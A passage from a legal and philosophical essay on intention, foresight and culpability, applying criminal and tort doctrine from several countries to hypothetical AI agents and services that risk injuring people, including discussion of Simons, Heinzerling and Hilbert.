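The Court of Appeal took the evidential view in *Matthews and Alleyne* (2003). The defendants had thrown a youth from a bridge into a river, and the trial judge had treated foresight of virtually certain death as settling the question of intention. The court held that the judge had turned a rule of evidence into a rule of law, but upheld the convictions because the mistake had caused no injustice.

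On the evidential view, it is hard to say what the foresight is evidence of. If it is evidence that the landlord aimed at the injury, it is misleading in case B, since we already know that he didn't. He would be delighted to find the old man unhurt in the spring, so by Duff's test of failure he does not intend the injury, however probable it is. A jury that convicted him would have to use "intention" in a wider sense that includes some unwanted results, which is how the other side reads the law.

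Still, leaving the jury a choice can be useful. Suppose a father drops his daughter from the window of a burning flat, knowing that the fall will break her legs. If foreseeing a virtually certain result is the same as intending it, he intended to injure her seriously and needs a defence such as necessity. If foresight is only evidence of intention, jurors can decline to find that he intended the injury. But two juries could then agree on everything the landlord knew and wanted and still return different verdicts.

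### The American tests

The *Model Penal Code* avoids this dispute by making foresight a separate grade of fault. A landlord who is aware that the injury is "practically certain" causes it knowingly, and nobody has to decide whether he also intended it. The distinction makes little difference for murder, because the Code's definition covers both purposeful and knowing killings. The Code gives no figure for practical certainty, but it seems safe to say that 99.9% qualifies and 60% does not.

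Below practical certainty, the question is whether the landlord was reckless, which depends on whether the risk he knowingly took was "substantial and unjustifiable". A fixed threshold for a substantial risk, say 10%, would not settle this. The surgeon in Duff's example runs a risk of death well above 50% and is not reckless, because the operation is her patient's only chance. Someone who dropped bricks off a motorway bridge for fun would be reckless at a far lower probability. Pennsylvania's version of the definition requires courts to consider "the nature and intent of the actor's conduct" and the circumstances known to the person, so the reasons for taking a risk help to decide whether taking it was reckless.

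At 60%, the landlord has no excuse that a court would accept, but at 1% more depends on the details. A 1% chance of serious injury in one winter is appalling for a lift, and saving a caretaker's wages does little to justify it. If the agent's job was to get a bedridden tenant out of a building filling with gas, a 1% chance of breaking his arm would be well worth taking. English courts reach similar answers by asking whether taking the risk was unreasonable in the circumstances as the person knew them.

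Judges resist percentages even when applying a statute seems to require one. In *Matthew Haydon v R* (2026), a man had made explosives in his mother's house. He poked about 40 grams of one while drying it, and it blew up and badly injured him. His offence required an explosion "likely to endanger life" or to cause serious injury to property. His lawyer argued that "likely" means a chance above 50%. The trial judge told the jury that it meant "could well", partly because it would be strange to punish an explosion that was just more likely than not to damage property but not one with a slightly lower chance of killing somebody. The Court of Appeal dismissed Haydon's appeal. Counsel had referred to an earlier judge's remark that he could properly call a horse at 5–1 likely to win the Derby. Those odds correspond to a chance of about one in six, the same as in case A.

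### A game of Russian roulette

A person can commit murder in parts of the United States without intending death or being nearly certain of it. *Commonwealth v. Malone*, decided by the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1946, is an extreme example. James Malone, aged 17, and his friend William Long, aged 13, had a five-chamber revolver loaded with one cartridge. Malone suggested a game of "Russian Poker", and Long told him to go ahead. Malone put the gun to Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. He apologized after the third pull fired the shot that killed Long.

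Malone testified that he had loaded the chamber just to the right of the firing position and did not expect the gun to go off. The jury accepted that he had not meant to kill his friend but convicted him of second-degree murder, which at the time required malice without an intention to kill. The court upheld the verdict. It held that malice can consist in intentionally doing "an uncalled-for act in callous disregard of its likely harmful effects on others". It estimated the risk to be "at least sixty per cent", presumably because three pulls would reach three of the five chambers.

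A 60% risk is low for a murder conviction by the English standard, and a jury following *Woollin* could not have convicted Malone of murder on those facts. The risk was so damning because he had no reason to run it, whereas a surgeon could have run the same risk blamelessly. The opinion relies on the 60% risk from Malone's three pulls of the trigger, so it does not establish that a single pull, at one in five or one in six, would also be murder. People sometimes read the case that way, and the court's reasoning about callousness might support them.

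A more recent decision makes that extension harder. Kevin Peters drank for hours, broke a car park barrier to get his car out, and was driving at about 113 miles per hour when he unbuckled his seatbelt to look for his phone. He hit another car and killed two people. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Kevin R. Peters* (2026), he argued before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania that malice in drink-driving cases requires death or serious injury to be "essentially certain". The court held that the same standard applies to driving drunk as to firing a gun, which is conscious disregard of "an unjustified and extremely high risk". It added that the conduct must make death or serious injury very likely, though not guaranteed.

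Nobody calculated the probability that Peters would hit someone, and it is far from obvious that the figure was above 60%. The judges emphasized how easily he could have avoided the risk. A colleague had offered him a lift home, and he could have pulled over before reaching for the phone. So the landlord who foresees a 60% chance of killing his tenant might well be guilty of murder in Pennsylvania, especially if he could have used a safer system and didn't. He seems very unlikely to be guilty of murder if the chance he foresees is 1%, even if his reasons are just as bad.

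### Accepting the result

*Dolus eventualis* extends intention to results that are far from certain. In German law, a person has this form of intention if they recognise that a result is possible and accept it or come to terms with it. They are only negligent if they recognise the danger but seriously trust, and do not just vaguely hope, that all will be well. Two landlords who both put the risk at 60% can therefore have different grades of fault, depending on their attitude to it.

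In the best-known recent example, two men raced their cars through central Berlin one night in February 2016, ignoring red lights. One of them, driving at about 160 kilometres per hour, hit a car that was crossing on green and killed its driver. Berlin's regional court convicted both men of murder. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the verdicts in 2018, partly because the regional court had found that the men formed the intention only when they could no longer avoid the crash. An intention formed too late to affect what someone does cannot make the act intentional. A retrial again ended in murder convictions. The Federal Court upheld the conviction of the driver who hit the victim but set aside the other man's, and he was later convicted of attempted murder.

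Neither driver wanted a crash, which would have lost him the race, and no court had to find that a crash was more likely than not. The prosecution had to show that the driver saw that he might kill someone, accepted that risk and went ahead. His own danger counted in his favour, because few people accept a collision that may kill them too. The landlord cannot make that argument, because he lives somewhere else and is not in danger himself.

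South African courts use a similar idea. In *S v Van Aardt* (2009), a man savagely beat a fifteen-year-old whom he suspected of theft, and the boy died. The Supreme Court of Appeal held that the man had foreseen that the beating might kill, was reckless about whether it did, and was therefore guilty of murder. Recklessness here is part of a form of intention, whereas in the *Model Penal Code* it is a lower grade of fault. Some earlier judgments had required foresight of a "reasonable possibility" of death, but the court did not insist on this.

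In *Humphreys* (2013), the same court held that foresight alone is not enough for murder. A minibus driver taking children to school overtook a queue of cars waiting at a railway crossing and drove in front of a train, and ten children died. The court agreed that he must have foreseen the danger but replaced his murder convictions with culpable homicide, the South African offence of negligent killing. He had made the same manoeuvre before without harm and probably thought he could do it again. He had not reconciled himself to a collision in which he would probably have died as well.

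On this approach, a landlord who foresees a 1% chance of injury and thinks "if it happens, it happens" may intend the injury, while one who foresees a 60% chance and honestly trusts the agent's emergency stop may not. The size of the risk still matters as evidence, since hardly anyone will believe that a person seriously trusted that no injury would occur when injury was more likely than not. Still, it is strange that if two landlords installed the same agent in the same building at the same 1% risk, one would be guilty of an intentional crime because he was indifferent to the outcome. An English court would ask whether the risk was reasonable to take in both cases. That seems the better question at low probabilities, because indifference is hard to prove and does not make the lift more dangerous.

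### Refusing to find out

So far the landlord has known the odds. Suppose instead that the supplier offers him the agent's accident records and he declines to look, because he suspects they are bad and wants to be able to say he never knew. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and American courts can treat it as equivalent to knowledge.

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The manufacturer in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. Someone who merely ought to have asked is not wilfully blind. A landlord who skips the records because they are long and he assumes the agent is fine may well be negligent, but he does not meet this test.

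Even if a landlord meets both conditions, the law treats him as knowing only what he avoided learning. If the records show a 60% chance of injury, that knowledge makes him reckless and no worse. If they show 99.9%, a prosecutor could argue that he knew the injury was practically certain. But the Code's lower standard for knowing a fact applies to the agent's failure rate, not to the old man's future injury. To accept the prosecutor's argument, the court would have to infer from the landlord's knowledge of the failure rate that he knew injury was practically certain.

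Avoiding the records would rarely save him from a finding of recklessness. A man who won't look because he fears what he will find is already aware of a risk, and taking that risk is harder to justify when checking is easy. In Germany, his refusal might also count as evidence that he accepted the harm. If he would have switched the agent on whatever the records showed, it is hard to believe he was relying on the risk being low.

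### Is purpose always worse?

The *Model Penal Code*'s four grades of fault rank the woman in case A above the landlord, whatever the odds. Antill argues in *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law* that this ranking is often wrong. He compares Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for over nine minutes, with women who kill abusive partners. Chauvin claimed he was only trying to help arrest Floyd. Many of the women killed on purpose, but did so because they saw no other way out of what one study called an "entrapping life situation". The law generally treats purposeful killings as more serious, though many people would think Chauvin showed less concern for human life.

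The traditional reply is that someone who acts purposefully is committed to the harm. Suppose two people are each trying to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. One diverts it onto a track where a bystander is standing, and the other pushes a bystander in front of it. If the bystander runs away, the first person is relieved, but the second has to drag him back to stop the trolley. A fence can therefore protect people from someone who is merely callous, while a purposeful person will look for a way round it. On this view, the purposeful person is both more blameworthy and more dangerous.

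Antill answers that this covers only cases where the victim becomes harder to reach. He says we should also ask what happens when a harmless alternative appears. The woman trapped with a violent husband would take a place in a shelter if there was one, even if she had to give something up. The callous person would not bother to use a safer method, because the victim's safety doesn't matter to him. Antill calls the reluctant person's readiness to look for and use alternatives an "avoidance commitment", and thinks the law should give it weight. His examples of people who benefit from the present hierarchy include landlords who skimp on safety to save money.

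This seems partly right. If the landlord would refuse a much safer agent that cost ten pounds a month more, he is worse than one who searched hard for a safer agent and couldn't find one, even if both foresaw the same risk. But the argument compares a reluctant person who acts purposely with a callous person who acts recklessly, so the two differ in both callousness and purpose. Between two equally callous people, the one who is also trying to injure somebody still seems worse. The argument also does little to lessen the blame of the woman in case A, because if she wants the man injured for its own sake, no alternative would satisfy her.

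### How ordinary people draw the lines

In *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?*, Mueller, Solan and Darley (2012) tested whether people without legal training share these distinctions. Participants read about an employer whose conduct injured an employee, then judged what he should pay or suffer. The experimenters varied the employer's state of mind and what he knew about the danger.

When asked to describe the employer's state of mind, participants distinguished the grades of fault roughly as the law does. They treated knowingly causing harm as equivalent to causing it intentionally, as American private law does. But when deciding liability, they also held an employer who had knowingly put someone at even a low risk as responsible as one who had meant to cause the injury, although they did not choose "intentional" as the best description of his state of mind. Mueller and colleagues suspect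 that participants decided how much he deserved to pay on moral grounds, and that the finer distinctions had little influence on this decision.

This may help explain why the wording of jury directions has caused so many appeals. Jurors who hear that a "substantial risk" is enough for murder may find that natural. The categories jurors are given also seem to matter. Mott and Solomon (2026), in *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, found that people understand "knowingly" and "recklessly" more narrowly after seeing the concepts that the law contrasts with them. A juror who can choose only between murder and acquittal may therefore understand "knowingly" more broadly than one who is shown all four grades of fault.

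Participants were less willing to call the injury intentional when the employer did not know when it would happen. Not knowing how it would happen made a bigger difference, and few participants then judged the harm intentional or imposed heavy consequences. The landlord may be almost sure that the agent will hurt the old man but not know whether it will do so with the lift, the doors or the heating. Neither the *Woollin* test nor the Code's definition of knowledge requires him to foresee the mechanism, so a jury might be more lenient towards him than the law is.

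## Near-certain harm to someone unknown

The landlord in case B endangered one particular tenant, so his chance of hurting that man was the same as his chance of hurting anybody. The company in case C is almost certain to injure some of its users, but any one use has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing injury. The company doesn't want the injuries, so it does not cause them purposely. Whether it causes them knowingly depends on whether the chance that matters is that of injuring anybody or that of causing injury in a single use.

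### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose each use of the service has a probability *p* of seriously harming the user, and what happens in one use has no effect on any other. A single use is then harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and all of *n* uses are harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one injury is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the expected number of injuries is *np*. When *p* is one in a million, the figures are:

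| Number of uses | Chance of at least one injury | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1 million | about 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | about 99.995% | 10 |

Ten is only an average, but the company can be about 92% sure that the number will be between five and fifteen.

These results depend on the uses being independent. Suppose the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw. If it does, it will injure someone once in every ten thousand uses, and if it doesn't, it will injure nobody. The average risk per use is still one in a million and the expected number of injuries is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets hurt and a 1% chance that about a thousand people do. This company is risking its users' safety, but it isn't practically certain of injuring anyone. So the average risk and the number of uses don't by themselves show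 what a company knows. From here on, the company in case C has tested its service thoroughly and has good reason to treat the uses as independent.

### Does the company injure people knowingly?

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person can cause harm knowingly without knowing who the victim will be, as long as they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause that harm. If the company's conduct is running the service, injury to somebody is practically certain, and on a literal reading the company causes all ten injuries knowingly. But it never injures anyone knowingly if its conduct is answering one user's question, because no single answer is practically certain to cause an injury.

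The literal reading has odd results. Suppose the company splits into ten firms, each handling a million uses. Each firm has a 63% chance of injuring someone, which is well short of practical certainty, so none of them injures anyone knowingly. But splitting or merging companies can hardly change how culpable their managers are when the same users run the same risks from the same software.

Under a literal reading, the company's reasons for taking the risk would also be irrelevant. Unlike recklessness, knowledge under the Code does not depend on whether the risk was justified, presumably because hardly anything justifies an act that is practically certain to injure a particular person. But a hospital that performs a hundred thousand operations is practically certain to injure some patients by mistake. If that counted as injuring them knowingly, even a hospital that did its ordinary work well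 would need a separate defence, such as having chosen the lesser evil.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on compensation for injuries, says in section 1 that a person intends a result if they act with the purpose of producing it or know that it is substantially certain to follow. Comment e to that section says the second part should apply only when the person knows that the conduct will harm a particular victim or someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area". The test becomes less persuasive as the potential victims become harder to identify, the period grows longer and the chain of causes grows more complicated. A railway company can be sure that its trains will injure people over the years, and a knife manufacturer can be sure that some customers will cut themselves, but neither injures them intentionally.

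A federal court in Maryland had reached a similar conclusion in *Shaw v. Brown & Williamson* (1997). Robert Shaw, a lorry driver who did not smoke, developed lung cancer after years of sharing a cab with a colleague who did. He sued the cigarette manufacturer for battery, which requires intentional contact. The court held that the manufacturer may have known that smoke would reach some non-smokers, but that this was not enough to show intent without knowledge that it would reach a particular one.

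Comment e would almost certainly protect the company in case C from a claim that it injured its users intentionally, because they are not a small class and may live on several continents. The comment would not protect the company from a negligence claim, and it does not fully explain why the size of the class should matter.

### Simons on concentrated risks

In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, distinguishes individualized knowledge, which is awareness that an act will harm a particular victim, from statistical knowledge, which is awareness that an activity or a series of acts will very probably harm one or more people. He argues that acting with individualized knowledge is usually much harder to justify and much more culpable.

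His central comparison is between two builders. The first starts a large project, knowing from experience that some worker will almost certainly be seriously injured or killed. She takes the usual precautions, and ordinarily she isn't even negligent. The second continues her project knowing that it will almost certainly kill one particular worker. For example, he might be trapped in the foundations when she orders her crew to pour the concrete anyway. Both builders are nearly certain that their work will cause a death, but only the second seems to be a killer.

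Knowing who the victim is cannot explain the difference. If the second builder sees only a hand waving from the pit and has no idea whose it is, her order is just as bad. The same is true of a bomber who knows no one in the crowd. Simons relies on two principles instead.

One view is that scale alone does not make a person more culpable. Someone who knowingly imposes many risks, each of them justified, does not become culpable just because together they make harm nearly certain. A careful driver has only a tiny chance of seriously injuring someone on any one journey. If she drives for a living all her life, that chance becomes much larger, and for a firm with ten thousand equally careful drivers it approaches certainty. It would be odd to tell the last driver to join that her ordinary trip across town is wrong because the other 9,999 are also on the road.

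The other principle is that concentrated risks need a specially strong justification. A 99% chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of 990,000 people both have an expected cost of 0.99 lives. Simons would still judge them differently, because in the first case a single person bears almost the whole burden. The trapped worker could reasonably ask why he should die so that the building can open on time. Each of the 990,000 has a much weaker complaint, at least beforehand, particularly if they all benefit from whatever creates the risk. (Whether spreading a risk thinly can make it permissible is a larger question in moral philosophy.)

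Together, these principles favour the company. It has only statistical knowledge, no user bears a concentrated risk, and an injury is nearly certain only because there are so many uses. If the risk of each use is justified, the company is not culpable for the ten injuries, though a court might still order it to pay for them.

Both principles have limits. The principle about scale covers only risks that are already justified. A man who occasionally fires a rifle over a city for fun cannot excuse himself by showing that each shot was very unlikely to hit anyone. The demand for a stronger justification is only a presumption, and it is sometimes overridden. A pilot whose engines have failed may steer towards a single house to avoid a school, knowing that the man in its garden will probably die.

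It is also unclear how concentrated a risk has to be. If the builder knows that her method will kill exactly one of a crew of ten, each worker has a 10% chance of dying, and comment e would treat the crew as a small class. If it will kill exactly one of ten thousand workers, each has a 0.01% chance. Individualized knowledge becomes statistical knowledge somewhere between these two cases, but any precise boundary would be arbitrary. The distinction can still be valid without a precise boundary, as the one between tall and short is, but a court could not settle every case by asking which kind of knowledge the defendant had.

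### Statistical victims are people too

Some writers think this lets companies off too lightly. Lisa Heinzerling (2000), in *The Rights of Statistical People*, objects to American regulators putting a price on the lives their safety rules would save. At the time, the Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at $5.8 million and the Department of Transportation at $2.5 million. The analysts who developed such figures explained that they applied only to "statistical" lives, not to those of named people. But nobody thinks a man may shoot his enemy if the killing is worth $10 million to him and a life is priced at less. Heinzerling asks why it should be more acceptable to let a factory's pollution kill people because cleaning it up would be expensive.

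She considers whether a "statistical life" is the life of a real person whom nobody can yet identify, or only a sum of small risks to many people. She rejects the second meaning because the analysts themselves don't use it consistently. For example, they adjust their figures for how many years of life a rule would save, but a sum of small risks has no remaining lifespan. Under the first meaning, she argues that being unidentified doesn't justify weaker protection, because anyone in danger can be described either statistically or as an individual. A regulator who gives great weight to the description may simply be endorsing the public's indifference to certain kinds of people.

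To illustrate her point, suppose a wholesaler learns that one jar in a shipment of ten million contains a deadly poison. He can't tell which, and destroying the shipment would cost him £30 million, so he sells all the jars. Each jar has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing its buyer, a tenth of the chance of injury in case C, and the buyers are a large class. Yet when somebody dies, most people would probably say that he knowingly sold the jar that killed her. Simons could reply that the risk to the shoppers was unjustified, but £30 million is far more than those agencies thought a life was worth. The case seriously challenges the idea that spreading a risk over enough people changes what the person imposing it has done.

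In *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law* (2006), Heinzerling argues that the moral rule against knowing killing should play a role in environmental decisions, and that cost-benefit analysis is incompatible with it. Anthony Moffa builds on that essay in *Environmens Rea*, where he considers whether government officials could be criminally culpable for environmental policies and says it does not matter that "the identities of the dead are unknown". David Arkush and Donald Braman take a similar idea further, arguing that prosecutors can charge fossil fuel companies with homicide when climate disasters kill people, according to Public Citizen's announcement *Prosecutors Should Consider Homicide Charges Against Big Oil*. Public Citizen is an American campaign group, and Arkush runs its climate programme. He and Braman also accuse the companies of running disinformation campaigns, which would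 be blameworthy even if no one could predict the number of deaths, so their case does not rest on statistical knowledge alone.

The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell object to the distinction for a different reason. In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), they argue that legal rules should be judged entirely by how they affect people's well-being, and that ideas of fairness deserve no independent weight. On this view, ten injuries among ten million strangers are as bad as ten equally serious injuries to people on a list. Whether a victim is identifiable could still matter, for example because she is easier to warn, but the distinction would have no importance of its own.

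Heinzerling thinks statistical victims should have the protection identified people already have, while Kaplow and Shavell would apply the same calculation to both groups. Neither argument is a full answer to Simons. He can agree that each of the ten injured users matters as much as the trapped worker, and that the company should compensate them all, but deny that it showed the same disregard for them as the builder showed for the worker.

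### The company declines a cheap fix

Suppose an engineer at the company finds a £50,000 change to the software that would prevent nine of the ten expected injuries without making the service less useful. The managers read her report, agree that she is right, and decide not to bother.

All three approaches condemn the managers for not buying the fix, which costs half a penny per use, or about £5,600 for each serious injury prevented. Kaplow and Shavell would want the company to buy it because the injuries cost much more than that. For Heinzerling, the managers have chosen to let people suffer serious injuries to save a small sum. Simons's principle about scale does not excuse them, because it covers only justified risks, and saving half a penny does not justify even a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury when the user gets nothing in return.

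Scale still matters here because writing the fix costs £50,000 however many people use the service. With only ten thousand uses, the fix would cost £5 per use and prevent an expected 0.009 injuries, at over £5.5 million per injury. Declining it might then be reasonable, but with ten million uses it is inexcusable. Each user faces the same risk at either company, but the larger company can remove that risk much more cheaply per person. This is compatible with Simons's principle if scale affects culpability only by changing what would justify the risk.

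A further difficulty is that the *Model Penal Code* requires a risk to be both "substantial" and unjustifiable for recklessness. The managers' risk is clearly unjustifiable, but one in a million may not be substantial. If a court looked only at the risk to each user, the managers might escape even a finding of recklessness, although they had turned down the chance to prevent nine serious injuries for the price of a car. It would be more sensible to count the risk of running the service as a whole. This requires aggregation, but someone who accepts Simons's view can allow it, because adding up the risks to decide whether they are large enough to concern the criminal law is different from treating the total as proof that the company injured people knowingly.

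The approaches diverge again if the fix is expensive, say £5 billion, or about £556 million per injury prevented. Kaplow and Shavell would almost certainly let the company decline, since the same money could prevent far more suffering elsewhere. Simons's principles would probably allow it too, if the service is useful enough to justify its remaining risk. Heinzerling's argument supports the opposite conclusion, because she objects to making a person's protection from harm depend on what it costs somebody else. Taken strictly, her objection would require the company to pay for the fix or close the service, and it would be hard to explain why railways and hospitals could stay open. Her argument is much stronger against the managers who ignored the cheap fix, but they were in the wrong even without a special rule about knowledge.

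### Choosing the distribution

Martin Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, an article in the American scientific journal *PNAS*, that the randomness of an AI system does not give the company another excuse, even though nobody chose the output that injured a user. Whoever builds a machine learning system has to specify what it should optimize before it can learn anything, and other people then choose its training data, its setting and its safeguards. Together, these people choose the process that determines how likely each output is. Hilbert concludes that designed randomness "does not defeat culpability" and only moves it from the single output to the choice of distribution. He grades that choice by what the designers knew, or should have known, about its rare but harmful results.

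Hilbert illustrates this with dice. The maker of a die with only one face knows how it will land, while the maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the distribution but no particular roll. Suppose rolling the same number five times in a row causes damage and every other result is harmless. Hilbert puts the chance at 0.01% and thinks a clear warning might be enough to shift responsibility from the maker to the person rolling. (The true figure is about 0.08%, since any of the six numbers could be the one that repeats.) He says a language model is in effect a die with an astronomical number of sides, which its developers have weighted through training.

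Setting a model's temperature is one way of choosing a distribution. An operator who raises the temperature of a medical chatbot to make it sound livelier chooses to have more mistakes, without choosing any particular one. The company that declined the cheap fix is an even clearer example. To save £50,000, it chose a distribution with about ten injuries in ten million uses instead of about one.

Several people usually shape the distribution, and Hilbert divides their decisions into five layers, numbered from zero:

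- **Layer 0, the objective.** Investors and developers decide what the system will optimize.
- **Layer 1, training.** The developer selects the data and adjusts the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.
- **Layer 2, deployment.** A company, perhaps a different one, decides who will use the system, for what purpose and with which warnings and safeguards.
- **Layer 3, use.** The user writes the instructions, sometimes in a deliberate attempt to get something harmful.
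- **Layer 4, aftercare.** Users and operators watch for harm and act when they find it.

At each layer, he would have a court ask whether the conduct is attributable to that party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and how much responsibility the party should bear. For instance, if a shop removes a model's safeguards before selling it as a companion for lonely teenagers, much of the responsibility moves from the developer to the shop.

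A warning helps less in case C than in the dice example, because anyone can count to five, but a user can't tell that her next question is the one in a million. Warnings also work badly when the people at greatest risk are least able to act on them, as in Hilbert's main example of scale.

### What OpenAI measured

The example comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people fall into more than one group.

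These small percentages represent many people. Irina Raicu points out in *About chatbot psychosis* that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to its chief executive. 0.07% of them is 560,000 people. Hilbert uses a later figure of 900 million and gets 630,000. But when he quotes the estimate, he leaves out the words "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to", which makes the percentages appear to measure psychosis or mania itself.

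The missing words matter because the condition is rare and the detection is imperfect. OpenAI compares the problem to medical screening. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test catches 99% of cases but also flags 1% of healthy people, then out of a million people it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, but it does not say that its own system is as inaccurate as the test in this example.

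The figures also do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused. Some of these people would have been ill anyway, some may have received good advice, and some may have become worse because of its answers. The 0.07% is therefore a different kind of number from the one in a million in case C. To estimate how many people the service injures, we would need to know how many of these people would have been better off without it.

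The figures are still relevant to what the company knew and could change. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations. On a test of more than a thousand deliberately challenging conversations, the new version met those standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. These are the company's own standards and scores, but they support Hilbert's claim that the frequency of bad outputs is partly a design choice. A company that has measured an improvement this large would struggle to argue later that it could do nothing about the problem.

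Detection could also bring the company's statistical knowledge closer to individualized knowledge. Suppose that all the injuries in case C happen to 0.07% of users, who use the service no more than anyone else. The average risk is still one in a million per use, but for this group it is about one in 700 per use. If the company can identify them, it can no longer say that it exposes everybody to the same negligible risk. One in 700 is still far from practical certainty, and false positives would make the average risk among flagged users lower still. But if the company knew this and kept treating flagged users like everyone else, it would be imposing a fairly concentrated risk on people it could have protected, and Simons's second principle would start to count against it.

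### Is choosing the odds the same as intending the harm?

Neither Simons nor Hilbert thinks that a company can escape blame merely because it could not predict which user it would injure. Both would consider the risk the company created and whether it could reasonably have reduced that risk. They disagree about the importance of large numbers and, less obviously, about the role of intention.

Hilbert says that when percentages and absolute numbers lead to different conclusions, the law goes by the absolute numbers. He points out that the United States has prosecuted fewer than forty people for treason, a tiny share of the population, and nobody takes this to mean that treason is unimportant. Aircraft hijackings are just as rare, yet airports screen every passenger. But traitors and hijackers act on purpose, so we can learn little from the seriousness of their rare crimes about a company whose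 useful service occasionally injures someone by accident. The hijacking example does show that governments may reasonably spend a lot to prevent rare harms, but not that an airline is more culpable for a hijacking because it flies more planes. Simons's view is more convincing on this point.

People intentionally choose an AI system's objectives, data and safeguards, but it does not follow that they intend what results. Hilbert describes the system's output as a composite of "layered human intents", and claims that the chain of intention from the objective to the output never breaks with present systems. But a couple may intentionally have a child and send him to a particular school without intending him to bully his classmates, even if their choices helped to make him a bully.

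He quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending "the means you take to your chosen end". The remark is right, but the ten injuries in case C are not a means to anything. The company would earn just as much, and probably more, if nobody got hurt, so by Duff's test of failure it does not intend them. The remark would have more force against a company whose profits depended on the harm itself, such as one that made money by keeping users compulsively attached to its product.

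The dice analogy has a similar problem. Hilbert says that the maker of the one-faced die has "purpose-level intent" about the result because he knows how the die will land. Under the *Model Penal Code*, which Hilbert cites as his scale of culpability, such foresight counts as knowledge. Whether the maker also has a purpose depends on why he made the die. Knowledge and purpose often carry similar penalties, but treating foresight as purpose would blur the difference between the company and the woman in case A.

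Hilbert says that the maker of the fair die acts purposively towards the design but only recklessly or negligently towards a particular harmful roll, depending on what was foreseeable. He therefore does not conclude that developers intend every harmful output. Applied to case C, his view gives much the same answer as Simons's: the company chose the risk intentionally, and whether it was reckless or negligent depends on what it knew and could have done about it. Hilbert's claim about distributions is sound and useful, but "responsibility for design choices" would describe it better than "intent". A jury told that the company's intentions ran unbroken from its objective to the injury might easily think the company had wanted somebody hurt. Hilbert, who discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, can make his case without giving that impression.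 The managers who rejected the £50,000 fix are culpable because they knowingly kept a worse distribution for a trivial saving, even if they hoped that all ten million uses would go well.

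## When the harm does not happen: attempts and outcome luck

On five runs out of six, the agent in case A does nothing harmful. Suppose the woman launches it, it sends a few pointless emails and stops, and the man never learns that anyone tried to put him in hospital. She can still be guilty of attempting to injure him, though not of injuring him, and the maximum sentence for the attempt may be just as long.

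### What counts as an attempt

In England and Wales, the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* makes a person guilty of an attempt if they do something "more than merely preparatory" to an offence and intend to commit it. The woman intends the injury even though the odds of it are low, so her guilt depends on whether she went beyond preparation. According to teaching notes from Oxford University Press, courts ask whether a defendant has "actually tried" to commit the offence or has only got ready to do so.

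A person can do a lot and still only be preparing. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man entered a school's lavatories with a knife, rope and masking tape but did not approach any pupil. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment. Choosing an agent, testing it and drafting its instructions would probably be preparation too. Once the woman launches the agent, though, she has nothing left to do except wait.

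Section 5.01 of the *Model Penal Code* offers three ways to prove an attempt. The person may have done something that would be a crime if the circumstances were as they believed. They may have acted with the purpose of causing a harmful result, or believing they would cause it, without having to do anything more. Or they may have taken a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The woman who has launched her agent fits the second description because she acted with the purpose of causing a result. If the police arrest her while she is still setting it up, she may already have taken a substantial step. The textbook section *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code* explains that the Code's test is what a person has already done rather than how much remains to be done, because someone who has deliberately gone that far is dangerous enough to justify stepping in.

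Neither law sets a minimum chance of success. The woman would be guilty whether her agent worked one time in six or one in sixty. Under the 1981 Act, an attempt carries the same maximum sentence as the completed offence, which is life imprisonment for causing serious injury with intent. The Code goes further, because it defines aggravated assault to include both causing serious injury on purpose and attempting to, and grades them equally.

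The crime she is guilty of attempting depends on what she wanted. If she only wanted to injure the man seriously but the agent kills him, English law makes her a murderer. If he is unhurt, she isn't guilty of attempted murder, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill. Lord Goddard discussed this difference in *Whybrow* (1951), where a man had wired up his wife's bath to give her an electric shock. Duff quotes his comment that the difference may seem illogical but is not, because in an attempt the intent becomes "the principal ingredient of the crime".

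### When success is impossible

The woman's lawyer might argue that the agent was never going to hurt anybody on this run, perhaps because the random draws meant it could only have sent those pointless emails. English law rejects this argument.

In *Regina v Shivpuri* (1986), a man had agreed to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass them on for £1,000. Customs officers arrested him outside Southall station with a package of powder in his bag. He confessed to dealing in what he took to be heroin or cannabis, but the powder was snuff or some similar harmless vegetable matter. The House of Lords upheld his convictions for attempt. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person can be guilty of an attempt even if the facts make the offence impossible, and courts judge the person's intention on the facts as he or she believed them to be.

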